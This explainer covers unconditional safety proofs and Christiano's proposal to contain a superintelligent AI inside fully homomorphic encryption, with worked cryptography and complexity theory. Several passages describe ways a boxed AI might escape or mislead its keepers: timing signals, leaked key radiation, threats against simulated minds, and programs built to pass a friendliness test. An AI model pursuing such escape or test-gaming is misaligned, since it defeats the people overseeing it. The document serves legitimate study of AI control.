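# Unconditional safety proofs for superintelligent systems: friendliness, containment and the assumptions they rest on

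## What it means to prove a superintelligent system safe

A safety proof for a superintelligent system is a mathematical argument that the system, or the enclosure in which it runs, cannot do harm of some stated kind. The question of whether such a proof can avoid unproved assumptions came up in December 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), a post by Paul Christiano, who then worked on cryptography and later became a prominent AI alignment researcher, proposed running a dangerous AI inside encryption and releasing only a successor program that passes an automatic test. A commenter objected that anyone building such a prison is bound to miss something. Christiano replied that if he proved the quarantine would work, it would work unless his computational assumptions were wrong, and that a proof without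 assumptions would hold unconditionally.

When cryptographers speak of a proof "without assumptions", they usually mean one that uses no unproved claim about what is hard to compute. Such a proof may still depend on people keeping a secret, or on hardware that leaks nothing, though a newcomer is likely to take the phrase as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

### What there is to prove

A superintelligence is a system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including finding flaws in human designs. Engineers usually gain confidence in a machine by testing it, but tests sample only some of the situations the machine may meet, and an adversary hunting for flaws will look for the situations the testers left out. A proof is appealing because it covers every situation that meets its assumptions, however clever the adversary is. Christiano listed the ways his own argument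 could fail: the proof might contain an error, physics might differ from what physicists expect, a problem he took to be hard for quantum computers might be easy, or the best attack might run faster than he estimated. All of these would be his own mistakes, and he argued that if he had made none, the AI would have no opportunity to outthink him.

Safety proofs for superintelligent systems aim to establish either containment or friendliness. A proof of containment, or boxing, shows that the box limits what a running program can affect, whatever the program's goals, so it holds for any program inside. A proof of friendliness, in the sense of the 2010 discussion, shows that one particular program's actions are good for humanity.

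A proof in the strict sense is a finite list of statements in a formal language. Each statement is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a computer can check the list line by line. The statement it proves is the specification, which may differ from what people want. A specification for containment can be short. One version requires that an outside observer see the same things, with the same probabilities, whichever program runs in the box. The 2010 discussion included no specification for friendliness. Christiano supposed, "optimistically" in his word, that researchers had found a class of programs whose friendliness a machine could verify, and he conceded that certifying friendliness was probably incredibly difficult.

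Eliezer Yudkowsky, the theorist who had made friendly AI a research goal, wanted to use proof more narrowly, to preserve the good intentions of a program's makers while the program rewrote itself up to a billion times. His techniques would not create those intentions, or work on a finished AI handed over by a hostile superintelligence, which is the case Christiano's scheme has to deal with. Yudkowsky added that proof does not make the whole process certain, but he thought it necessary because some parts were sure to fail without it.

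### Computational assumptions

A computational assumption is an unproved claim that no efficient algorithm solves a certain problem. The standard example is factoring. Multiplying the primes 53 and 61 to get 3,233 is easy on paper, but someone given only 3,233 has to search for the primes, for instance by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until the sixteenth prime, 53, works. For two primes of 300 digits each, schoolbook multiplication takes 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does almost instantly, while trial division would run through candidates up to about 10³⁰⁰. Much faster methods than trial division exist, but no publicly known method factors such numbers in a practical time on an ordinary computer. RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems, relies on factoring being much harder than multiplication, which nobody has proved.

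Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that on an input of length n it takes at most c·nᵏ steps for some fixed numbers c and k. Schoolbook multiplication is efficient in this sense because it takes about n² steps, so doubling the length quadruples the work. Trial division is not, because it can take about 10ⁿᐟ² steps on an n-digit number, so every two extra digits multiply the work by ten.

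P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, illustrates the question with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

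If P equals NP, every assumption of the kind that public-key encryption needs is false, because a codebreaker who can quickly check a guessed key could also quickly find the right one. Deployed systems might still survive for a while, since an algorithm can run in polynomial time and be too slow to use. A proof that a particular encryption scheme resists every efficient attack would therefore also prove that P differs from NP, and *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Terrisse, 2026) gives this as the reason why nobody has such a proof. Proving that P differs from NP would show that some problem in NP is hard, but that problem need not be factoring.

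Most computer scientists believe that P differs from NP, as Basu and Sabin (2026) note in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. The question was still open in early December 2026, but Anthropic had by then published a machine-checked proof that VP differs from VNP, an analogous statement about computing polynomials with additions and multiplications. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) ranks that proof as the year's most important result in the field so far, but advises readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon. Basu and Sabin quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as feeling "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off.

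Whether a mathematical proof threatens an encryption scheme depends on which mathematical claim the scheme uses. A commenter in 2010 feared that a boxed AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and come out able to decrypt the world's communications. Others replied that a proof would give no quick way to factor large numbers. Events so far are consistent with that reply. On 20 November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the hypothesis, found with the help of the company's Claude models. Eight days later, amid rumours of secret breakthroughs, there was no publicly demonstrated practical attack on RSA, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026).

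Christiano's box relies instead on an assumption about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Confidence in such an assumption can change by degrees. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on lattice problems behind two American encryption standards, and that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers judged that it fell far short of breaking either one.

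### Conditional and unconditional proofs

A conditional proof in cryptography is usually a reduction, which shows how to turn any efficient attack on the scheme into an efficient algorithm for a problem widely believed to be hard. If no such algorithm exists, then no efficient attack exists. Christiano used a reduction to argue that an encrypted AI could have no detectable effect on the world. If an efficient observer could detect an effect, the observer could distinguish the encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, and so break the encryption.

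An unconditional proof uses no computational assumptions. The simplest example is the one-time pad. Let s be a secret bit, let k be 0 or 1 according to a fair coin toss, and let c be 1 if s and k differ and 0 if they agree. Suppose c is published and k is kept secret. Since c equals k when s is 0 and the opposite of k when s is 1, it is 1 with probability one half in either case. An observer who sees only c therefore learns nothing about s, even with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers call this perfect secrecy.

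In 2010 Christiano thought it plausible that unconditional techniques for boxing an AI would arrive long before a proof of P ≠ NP, because whoever builds the box controls the code of the adversary inside it. But elsewhere in the same discussion he called the hope of having unconditionally secure schemes in time "sort of hopelessly optimistic". Terrisse responds by proposing secure multi-party computation, a protocol by which several parties compute on a secret that none of them can read alone. Two groups of cryptographers found protocols of this type in the 1980s that require no computational assumption.

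### Five kinds of premise

A premise is anything a safety argument takes as given. There are five kinds: computational, trust, physical, specification and foundational. Cryptographers rightly call a proof unconditional when it has no computational premises, but such a proof still depends on premises of the other four kinds.

Trust premises concern the conduct of people. In Terrisse's basic example, Alice, Bob and Charlie each hold one share of the secret program. Any two shares determine the program, while one alone gives no information about it. The secrecy proof therefore assumes that no two of them pool what they hold and, in its simplest version, that all three follow the protocol. Christiano's box also has a trust premise, because somebody must keep the decryption key. He accepted a commenter's point that a keeper might decrypt a rejected output out of curiosity, and hoped for a restricted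 key that would open only legitimate outputs. Moving from encryption to multi-party computation thus replaces an assumption about lattices with one about whether participants will collude, which no theorem can settle.

The physical premises are that the machine behaves as its mathematical model does and leaks no information that the model omits. Christiano himself warned that computations involving the key give off radiation, from which a sufficiently powerful AI might recover the key. Terrisse argues that Alice's computer cannot blow up because of the program it helps to run, since she would learn something about the program from the explosion, which the protocol rules out. This argument applies only to what the model counts as an observation. It also assumes that each party has a good source of randomness and that messages travel over private channels. Software bugs raise the same difficulty,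 because a proof about an encryption scheme applies to a program only if the program implements the scheme correctly.

Specification premises connect the formal statement to what people want. In 2010, one commenter said they would not trust a textbook on friendliness even from well-meaning human experts, because the hard part is choosing the axioms, not proving the theorems. Containment has a milder form of this problem. Another commenter imagined an AI that creates humanlike minds inside the box and threatens to torture them unless its keepers let it out. The threat can work without any signal leaving the box if the keepers expect it, and a specification about signals does not cover what they then decide to do.

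Foundational premises concern the proof system itself. A proof system is sound if it proves only true statements, and a flaw in its axioms or proof-checking program could lead it to accept a proof of a false statement. A participant in the 2010 discussion asked Yudkowsky whether he would trust the soundness of his system enough to act on a proof that a hostile superintelligence had written. Proof alone cannot fully answer this question because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. At some point people have to accept a system on other grounds.

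Even the one-time pad depends on all four kinds of assumption. Somebody must hold k and keep it secret. The coin must be fair, and the device that compares s with k must not leak either of them. The theorem guarantees that the value of the bit stays hidden, but not the fact that somebody sent one, which may or may not be what the sender needed. The derivation rests on elementary probability, which hardly anyone doubts, though it too starts from axioms. The proof is "unconditional" in the sense that unlimited computing power does not help an observer. This is valuable against an adversary of unknown intelligence, but a colluding participant or a radiating wire can defeat the scheme without any computation.

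### Two positions on where the difficulty lies

Terrisse began work on cryptographic boxes in 2023 and thought that unconditional proofs seem possible for control (stopping a superintelligence from achieving bad objectives) but nearly impossible for alignment (giving it good ones). Containment is a form of control in this sense. The argument has some force, since a containment theorem can treat the contents of the box as an arbitrary string of bits and need not mention human values. Terrisse did not claim that a proved box would be safe, and guessed that a superintelligence would have about a 95 percent chance of finding a flaw even if thousands of cryptographers had approved the design, with nearly all of that risk coming from premises other than the containment theorem.

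Christiano wrote in 2010 that "the weak point of the scheme is the friendliness test, not the quarantine." He later commented that he still thought the cryptography was fine but no longer endorsed the proposal or found it interesting. Christiano and Terrisse agree that containment is more tractable than friendliness, but they disagree about the purpose of a box. Terrisse saw no use in running a superintelligence and wanted a box only so that the world might survive if somebody ran one anyway, and such a box can stay shut. Christiano wanted to use programs submitted by the boxed AI, so his scheme needs a test that never passes a dangerous one. Wrongly rejecting a good program does little harm, but a single wrong acceptance may be fatal, and the AI may be searching for a dangerous program that passes the test.

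The danger resembles Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. A school that pays teachers by exam results, for example, may get better results without better-educated pupils. Applying the law here is an interpretation, since the participants did not describe their dispute this way. In this interpretation, the friendliness test is the measure, friendliness is what it is meant to measure, and the contained AI is the optimizer. A formal proof would not remove the concern, because an AI can satisfy a specification exactly and still produce a program that its readers would have rejected had they understood it.

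## Running an AI inside encryption

Christiano's box runs the AI on an ordinary computer but keeps the AI's code, memory and output encrypted throughout, so nobody without the key can tell what the AI is doing. It uses fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which lets anyone compute on data without being able to read it.

Cryptographers wanted FHE for a more ordinary purpose. A hospital, for example, may want to rent computers from a cloud company without letting the company read its records, but under conventional encryption the company could do little except store them. The computer scientists Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos suggested in 1978 that computing on encrypted data might be possible, and the cryptographer Craig Gentry found the first plausibly secure way to do it in 2009. A year later, Christiano proposed using FHE to protect whoever runs the computer from an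 AI running inside the encryption.

### The scheme step by step

The operators of the box start by generating two keys. Anyone with the public key can encrypt data and compute on it while it stays encrypted. The operators keep the secret key, which is needed for decryption, somewhere isolated until step 5.

1. The operators encrypt the AI's code with the public key, together with whatever information about the world they want the AI to have.
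2. They run the encrypted code under a public interpreter for a fixed number of steps.
3. They keep the encrypted output and erase everything else, which destroys the AI.
4. They apply the friendliness test to the encrypted output. Christiano calls the program that does this the arbiter. Its verdict is a single encrypted bit.
5. They decrypt that bit. If it is a no, they stop.
6. If it is a yes, they run the successor program, still encrypted, and decrypt only the message that it produces.

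Step 2 puzzled several readers of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, who knew that FHE hides data but doubted that it could hide a program. Christiano replied that a program is also data, because it can be the input to an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions it reads. The operators know they are running an interpreter, but not what it is interpreting. One reader cited a theorem by Boaz Barak and colleagues, which shows that no method can obfuscate every program, or make it unreadable while still letting anyone run it. The theorem does not rule out Christiano's scheme, because it concerns programs whose outputs are visible to whoever runs them, and an encrypted program produces only encrypted outputs.

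The AI outputs a string of an agreed length, and the arbiter examines it only after the AI has stopped running. Christiano added that the box could be useful even without a theory of friendliness. If a problem has exactly one correct answer and a program can check it, the arbiter can release the answer when it is correct, and the AI can choose only whether to give it.

### Computing on encrypted bits

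Van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, describe a scheme that needs only the arithmetic of whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, the sender picks a large random number q and a small random number r, and computes

c = pq + 2r + m.

To decrypt, the key holder divides c by p and looks at the remainder, which is 2r + m. Since 2r is even, an even remainder means m is 0 and an odd remainder means m is 1.

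Let p be 101, and encrypt the bit 1 twice. With q = 7 and r = 2, the ciphertext is 707 + 4 + 1 = 712. With q = 5 and r = 3, it is 505 + 6 + 1 = 512. Someone who does not know p can still add these two numbers and get 1,224, which is 12 × 101 + 12. The remainder, 12, is even, so the sum decrypts to 0, the XOR of the two bits (1 if they differ and 0 if they match). The product of the two ciphertexts is 364,544, which is 3,609 × 101 + 35. The remainder, 35, is odd, so the product decrypts to 1, the AND of the two bits.

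XOR and AND gates are enough to build any computation of fixed length, if the constant 1 is available (XOR with 1 flips a bit). Gentry notes in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* that a program that runs for T steps becomes a circuit of at most T × log T gates, up to a small constant factor. The computer works through the circuit gate by gate, adding ciphertexts for each XOR and multiplying them for each AND.

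An attacker wants to find p. If the ciphertexts were exact multiples of p, this would be easy, because Euclid's algorithm quickly finds the greatest common divisor (GCD) of even very large numbers. For example, the GCD of 707 and 505 is 101, but the actual ciphertexts are 712 and 512, and their GCD of 8 doesn't reveal p. Finding p from near-multiples of it is called the approximate GCD problem, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it when the numbers are long enough. With numbers as short as these, an attacker could guess the small additions. Gentry's example sizes depend on a security parameter λ, which sets how much work an attack should take. The remainder of a new ciphertext has λ bits, p has λ² bits and q has λ⁵ bits.

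In the public-key version, the public key is a list of encryptions of 0. A sender who does not know p encrypts a bit by adding it to a random selection from the list.

### Noise and bootstrapping

Cryptographers call the remainder "noise". It has to stay between −p/2 and p/2, or the key holder may read the wrong bit. In the example, the two original ciphertexts have noise 5 and 7, their sum has noise 12 and their product has noise 35, all below 50.5. Multiplying the product by a third encryption of 1, say 609 (which is 6 × 101 + 3), raises the noise to 35 × 3 = 105. This is more than p, so the key holder finds a remainder of 4 and reads 0 instead of the correct answer, 1.

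Multiplication causes most of the noise growth, because it roughly adds the lengths of the two noises, while addition lengthens the noise by at most one bit. With Gentry's sizes, the noise starts at λ bits and p has λ² bits, so the computer can multiply at most about λ fresh ciphertexts together before decryption fails. If λ is 128, a common choice in cryptography, this is far too few to run an AI.

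Decrypting a ciphertext removes its noise, but the computer must not have the secret key. Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, decrypts the ciphertext inside a second layer of encryption. Suppose a noisy ciphertext c encrypts m under key 1, and the operators have published secret key 1 encrypted under key 2. The computer encrypts the bits of c under key 2 as well, so m now has two layers of encryption. It then runs the decryption procedure, written as a circuit of XORs and ANDs, on the encrypted bits of c and the encrypted key. Because decrypting c with secret key 1 gives m, the result is an encryption of m under key 2. The old noise is gone, and the amount of new noise depends only on how complicated the decryption circuit is.

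If a scheme can evaluate its own decryption circuit plus one more gate before the noise becomes too large, the computer can alternate between computing and refreshing the ciphertext indefinitely. Gentry compares this to a jeweller whose workers assemble necklaces inside locked gloveboxes, with gloves that stiffen after a minute. The jeweller puts the key to the first box inside the second. When the gloves stiffen, a worker can push the first box into the second, unlock it there and continue with the second box's gloves.

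The integer scheme narrowly fails to meet this condition, because decryption requires dividing c by p, and long division is too complicated for the scheme to evaluate. Van Dijk and colleagues get around this by publishing a long list of numbers, a few of which add up to approximately 1/p. Only the key holder knows which ones. The computer multiplies c by every number on the list in advance, so the decryption circuit only has to add up a few of the results. Because the list contains a hint about p, the scheme's security also depends on the assumption that the secret subset is hard to find.

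### Learning With Errors

Most current FHE schemes rely on a different problem, Learning With Errors (LWE), or on variants of it with more algebraic structure. The computer scientist Oded Regev introduced LWE in 2005. Fix a whole number N, called the modulus, and do all arithmetic modulo N, which means keeping only remainders after division by N. The secret is a list of n numbers, s₁ to sₙ. A sample consists of n random numbers, a₁ to aₙ, and the number

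b = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ + e (modulo N),

where e is a small random error. The search version of the problem is to find the secret from many samples. The decision version is to tell such samples apart from samples in which b is completely random. The LWE assumption is that no efficient algorithm can solve the decision version noticeably better than by guessing.

For example, let N be 17 and the secret be (3, 5). If the random numbers are (4, 7), then 4 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 47, which is 13 modulo 17. Adding an error of 1 makes b equal to 14. Without errors, two samples would usually give two equations in two unknowns, which school algebra can solve. But the same algebra multiplies and combines the errors until they obscure the answer, at least when n is in the hundreds.

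To encrypt a 0, the sender leaves b unchanged. To encrypt a 1, the sender adds 8, about half of 17, to b and gets 22, or 5 modulo 17. To decrypt the 5, the key holder subtracts 13 and gets −8, or 9 modulo 17. This is much closer to 8 than to 0 or 17, so the bit is 1. An observer who cannot tell b from a random number learns nothing about whether the sender added 8. Like the integer scheme, FHE schemes based on LWE accumulate noise as they compute and need bootstrapping for long computations. Regev connected LWE to lattice problems that cryptographers had already studied, but whether to trust it against a superintelligence is a separate question.

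### Why the AI should have no detectable effect

The usual definition of security for these schemes is based on a game. An adversary sees the public key and picks two messages of the same length. A referee encrypts one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and the adversary guesses which. If the guess is right with probability 1/2 + ε, the adversary's advantage is ε. A scheme is semantically secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage, meaning that for any fixed k, the advantage is below 1/λᵏ when λ is large enough.

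Encryption must be randomized for a scheme to meet this definition, since otherwise the adversary could encrypt both messages and compare the results with the ciphertext it was given. The definition does not mention computing on ciphertexts, because anyone, including the adversary, can do this with the public key alone.

Christiano's reduction applies this definition to whole programs. Let A be the AI's code and let B be a harmless program of the same length, such as one that only counts. Suppose an efficient test could tell whether a computer was running an encryption of A or of B. The test could use the computer's heat, its power consumption, or events on the other side of the world. An adversary could then submit A and B as its two messages, run the ciphertext that comes back, apply the test and win the game. So if the scheme is semantically secure, no such test exists.

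This does not rule out effects too subtle for any efficient test to detect, but a catastrophe is easy to detect. If running A destroyed the building and running B did not, checking whether the building was still there would be an efficient test.

FHE schemes often encrypt a program bit by bit, which weakens the guarantee somewhat. Program A can be changed into program B one bit at a time. If both are L bits long and a test tells A from B with advantage δ, at least one of these changes must account for an advantage of δ/L or more, which gives an attack on the encryption of a single bit. A one-terabyte program has about 8 × 10¹² bits, so if no efficient adversary has an advantage greater than 10⁻³⁰ against one bit, no efficient test can detect the AI with an advantage greater than 8 × 10⁻¹⁸.

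One more reduction connects guessing bits in the integer scheme to the approximate GCD problem. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that an adversary with advantage ε could be turned into an algorithm that finds p with probability at least ε/2. Take a near-multiple of p, say z = pq + r. Given many randomized versions of z, the adversary guesses each time whether r is odd or even, and a majority vote makes the answer reliable. Since p is odd and anyone can see whether z is odd or even, this answer reveals whether q is odd or even. The binary GCD algorithm, a standard method for finding greatest common divisors, requires little more than this information, because it works by halving even numbers and subtracting odd ones from each other. Running it on two near-multiples often gives p plus a small error. Running it again on this number and one of the original near-multiples gives the binary digits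 of that near-multiple's q. Dividing the near-multiple by q and rounding then gives p.

The reductions hold for any string A, so the AI's intelligence matters only because its whole computation becomes part of the attack when the adversary runs the ciphertext. That computation includes any codebreaking algorithm the AI discovers. The hardness assumption therefore has to hold against algorithms nobody has thought of yet, and the operators have to choose λ large enough for the amount of computing they give the AI.

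Readers in the discussion proposed ways for the AI to signal despite the encryption. One suggested that it could send Morse code to someone watching the machine by alternating between pausing and computing. Christiano replied that nobody could give an encrypted program the ability to pause. The computer evaluates the same gates in the same order whatever the program does, so an observer cannot even tell whether the AI has given up. Another reader suggested that the AI could use the public key to search for data that, once encrypted, would look like a message to people outside. This fails if the random numbers used in encryption stay secret, because the AI then cannot predict what its ciphertexts look like. Christiano recommended getting fresh random numbers from a quantum source.

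### What the proof needs

The guarantee covers only observers who do not have the secret key. But somebody needs the key for steps 5 and 6, so it has to exist during or after the AI's run, and any hardware that leaks it would void the guarantee. Replacing the full key with the restricted one that Christiano hoped for would require a kind of obfuscated program. Barak's theorem rules out a general method for making such programs, but not every particular one. Christiano later commented that cryptographers had since found credible proposals for indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker notion that the theorem does not rule out. He thought it would be a more natural tool, though even slower.

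Bootstrapping adds a requirement called circular security. The simplest way to bootstrap uses one key pair throughout and publishes an encryption of the secret key under its own public key. Semantic security does not guarantee that this is safe, because the adversary in the game chooses messages without knowing the secret key and so cannot ask for an encryption of it. Gentry knew of no attack on the integer scheme that uses the encrypted key, but wrote that circular security is typically hard to prove.

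The operators could avoid this assumption by using a new key pair for each level of the circuit, with each secret key encrypted under the next public key. Van Dijk and colleagues state a theorem of Gentry's for this case. If an attack on the bootstrapped scheme has advantage ε, then some attack on the original scheme has advantage at least ε/(ℓd), where ℓ is the length of the secret key and d is the depth of the circuit. Suppose the AI runs for two hours at a billion steps per second, so that d is about 10¹³, and the key has 10⁴ bits. If no attack on the original scheme has an advantage above 10⁻³⁹, then no attack on the bootstrapped scheme has an advantage above 10⁻²², which seems good enough. But the operators would need 10¹³ key pairs. At one megabyte each, these would fill ten million one-terabyte drives, so in practice a long computation needs circular security.

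Unlike the key holder's device, the computer that runs the AI does not have to be secure against leaks. One reader asked how Christiano could know that the hardware had no flaws like Meltdown and Spectre, two processor vulnerabilities that let programs read data they should not have access to. Christiano answered that the proof assumes the device that encrypts and decrypts leaks nothing, but treats the computer doing the evaluation as an adversary. That computer holds only ciphertexts and the public key, so it could broadcast its entire memory without revealing anything about the AI.

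This is encryption's main advantage over an ordinary sandbox, which several readers preferred. One trusted a simple mechanism for denying access more than a cryptosystem because people can check it more easily for bugs. Christiano worried that an AI in a sandbox could still manipulate the physical hardware underneath it. Encryption adds complicated code, but a bug in the evaluation software cannot reveal the secret key, since that software never has it. Only the much smaller part of the code that generates keys, encrypts and decrypts could leak the key.

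The evaluating computer must still run the correct computation. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a 1, so a dishonest operator could send the key holder a forged yes in place of the arbiter's verdict, then the AI's own output in place of the successor's message. The AI could not arrange this by itself, because it has no detectable effect on the computer. One precaution would be to repeat the evaluation on several independent machines. Evaluation can be deterministic, so they should all produce identical ciphertexts.

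### The cost

In 2010 Christiano guessed that a single processor instruction would take about 300 encrypted operations, many of which could run in parallel. He concluded that a program would run "a couple billion times slower" under the cryptography of the time, given optimistic assumptions and dedicated hardware. He also thought the problem had received no serious attention, and would not be surprised if capable people could reduce the slowdown to a factor of around 100.

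Secrecy directly causes some of the slowdown. An ordinary program can look up one item in memory and ignore the rest, but a computer working with encrypted memory has to process every item, because skipping some would reveal that they were irrelevant. One reader calculated that a program with 500 megabytes of memory would therefore run at least 500 million times slower. For similar reasons, the encrypted program cannot stop early, and the operators have to fix the length of its output in advance.

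How much this matters depends on the kind of program. Christiano expected much smaller losses for functional languages such as Lisp, and speculated that a program might eventually run 10 times slower on 20 times as many processors. The reader with the 500-megabyte example pointed out that a simulated neural network would be nearly ideal, because each step uses all the connections anyway. Since today's leading AI systems are neural networks, memory access is probably less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2010.

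The cost of each operation is still high. In the integer scheme with Gentry's sizes, a ciphertext has about λ⁵ bits, so at λ = 128 a single encrypted bit takes up about 4 gigabytes. Schemes based on LWE are far more economical and can pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext. Estimates for FHE as a whole put the overhead at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times the cost of ordinary computation. Christiano imagined that the AI might need "a couple of hours" to design its successor. If the operators used the same amount of hardware as for an unencrypted run, two hours of computing would take the following times:

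| Slowdown | Where the figure comes from | Duration of a two-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | What Christiano thought might be achievable | 8 days |
| 1,000 | Low end of the estimates for FHE | 83 days |
| 1,000,000 | High end of the estimates for FHE | 228 years |
| 2,000,000,000 | Christiano's figure for 2010 | 456,000 years |

Encryption would make even a small neural network slow. Suppose BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters, needs five milliseconds to process a short text without encryption. At a slowdown of 100,000, which is within the range of the estimates, the same text would take more than eight minutes. Current large models have thousands of times as many parameters. In Christiano's scheme, the model is what must be contained, so the operators would have to encrypt its parameters as well as the text, and each multiplication then requires more computation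 than if only the text were encrypted.

Better algorithms and special-purpose chips could reduce these factors. But even a tenfold slowdown would put a company at a serious disadvantage if its competitors ran their systems unencrypted, and anyone who ran the same AI without a box would get its results first. *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* cites FHE's slowness and its need for computational assumptions as reasons to look for another kind of box. In the comment where he withdrew his endorsement of the proposal, Christiano also acknowledged that encrypted computation is slow in practice.

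## How far a computational assumption holds against a superintelligence

Christiano's reduction shows that an encrypted AI can have a detectable effect on the world only if an efficient attack on the encryption exists. Nobody has proved that no such attack exists. Confidence in this containment method therefore depends on a series of assumptions, and the ones computer scientists accept most readily are too weak to justify that confidence.

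### From P ≠ NP to fully homomorphic encryption

The weakest assumption in the series, that P differs from NP, concerns the worst case. If it is true, every efficient algorithm for finding 300 mutual friends fails on some networks, but those networks could be so rare that nobody would encounter one.

Encryption needs a problem that is hard on average, meaning hard for most of the inputs that some practical random procedure produces. Whoever sets the problem must also know the answer. A one-way function f meets both requirements. It is easy to compute, but an efficient algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output. Multiplying two large random primes is a candidate.

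From any one-way function, cryptographers can build digital signatures and secret-key encryption, in which the sender and receiver share a key. Public-key encryption appears to need more. In 1989 the complexity theorists Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed that the usual kind of construction, which treats the one-way function as a black box, cannot produce it. Impagliazzo later described five worlds that are consistent with what theorists have proved:

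| World | What is true there | What cryptographers can build |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP | Only schemes that need no computational assumption, such as the one-time pad |
| Heuristica | P differs from NP, but NP problems are easy on average | The same |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | The same, because nobody can produce hard problems together with their answers |
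| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Secret-key encryption and signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Public-key encryption, and perhaps FHE |

Christiano's box can exist only in Cryptomania, the world where public-key encryption is possible. Keeping both keys secret would not remove this requirement, because the cryptographer Ron Rothblum proved in 2011 that any secret-key scheme allowing general computation on ciphertexts can be turned into a public-key scheme.

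Assuming that LWE is hard is a stronger assumption than assuming that public-key encryption exists, since encryption could be based on another problem if LWE turned out to be easy. Regev gave a reason to believe LWE is hard by proving that an efficient algorithm for random LWE problems would yield an efficient quantum algorithm that approximately solves certain lattice problems on every lattice, including the hardest ones. However, the approximation is so loose that these lattice problems are probably not among the hardest in NP, so even a proof that P differs from NP would not show that they are hard. A box that bootstraps with a single key pair relies on both the hardness of LWE and circular security, a further assumption that nobody has derived from LWE.

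Secure FHE, like any public-key encryption, can exist only if P differs from NP, because if P equaled NP, keys that are easy to check would also be easy to find. But P differing from NP is not known to imply that secure FHE exists. P also differs from NP in Heuristica, Pessiland and Minicrypt, three hypothetical worlds that have no public-key encryption and that nobody has ruled out.

A participant in the discussion of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* pointed out that confidence in secure homomorphic encryption should be lower than confidence in P ≠ NP, and asked another participant how much lower. The second participant answered "significantly" and offered to bet at 100 to 1, without making clear which side would get those odds. The first participant put the probability of secure homomorphic encryption at about 0.75, given that P ≠ NP. On that estimate, someone 99 percent sure that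 P ≠ NP would be about 74 percent sure that a secure scheme exists. The operators of a box would have to be less confident, because they also have to pick the right scheme.

### Why proofs of hardness are out of reach

Theorists have shown that several of their standard methods cannot settle P versus NP. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay studied what happens if every algorithm can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of some fixed type in one step. They found one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. Many standard arguments, such as those in which one program simulates another, relativize, meaning that they work whatever the oracle. Such an argument cannot prove that P differs from NP, because it would also prove that they differ under the oracle that makes them equal.

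Alexander Razborov and Rudich found another obstacle in 1994. Many attempts to prove that a function is hard to compute rely on a property that most functions have, that no easy function has, and that a computer can quickly recognize from a table of the function's values. Razborov and Rudich called such arguments natural proofs. Checking for the property would distinguish random functions from easy ones. But sufficiently strong one-way functions can be used to build pseudorandom functions, which are easy to compute but which no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. So if such one-way functions exist, no natural proof can show that P differs from NP. Since the hardness of LWE implies that P differs from NP, a proof that LWE is hard would have to get past both obstacles.

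### Whether intelligence helps the attacker

The definition of security covers every efficient algorithm, including any that a superintelligence might invent for codebreaking. If LWE is hard, no efficient method for solving it exists, so a superintelligence with a realistic amount of computing power would fail for the same reason people do.

One reader objected that a designer shouldn't rely on barriers that look confusing to the designer, because the opponent may understand its own workings much better. Christiano replied that he had a proof that the barriers would look confusing to any system that could exist in the physical universe. Another participant described the designer's task as "you vs. the cryptographic design problem, not you vs. an AI." Cryptographic containment therefore has an advantage over an ordinary prison, whose designer has to foresee each way the prisoner might try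 to get out.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that LWE is hard, and most of the evidence for this is that people have tried and failed to solve it. A commenter thought the AI would most likely break the encryption, since people break codes fairly routinely and a superintelligence would be attacking a code designed by humans. Christiano conceded that nobody really knew whether the lattice problem behind Gentry's first scheme was hard, only that nobody had solved it.

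Failure to find an attack is stronger evidence that none exists if the searchers were likely to find one. Suppose someone initially thinks an efficient attack on a scheme is as likely to exist as not. If human experts had an 80 percent chance of finding an existing attack, their failure lowers the probability that one exists from 50 percent to about 17 percent. If they had only a 20 percent chance, their failure lowers it to about 44 percent. The commenter's objection is, in effect, that human experts would have had a low chance of finding many of the attacks within a superintelligence's reach. Human failure is then weak evidence, but not worthless, because a long record of failure is still more likely if the problem really is hard.

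Christiano argued that the schemes had a significant chance of being completely secure, and that otherwise "we lost nothing except a small amount of time." That is true if the operators would have run the AI anyway. But if they run it only because of the proof, a false assumption could do enormous harm. The commenter who expected the AI to break the encryption also thought that if an AI could destroy the world through the heat of its processor, the only real answer was not to run it. Another participant asked whether finding out that "we were wrong about lattices" would be any consolation.

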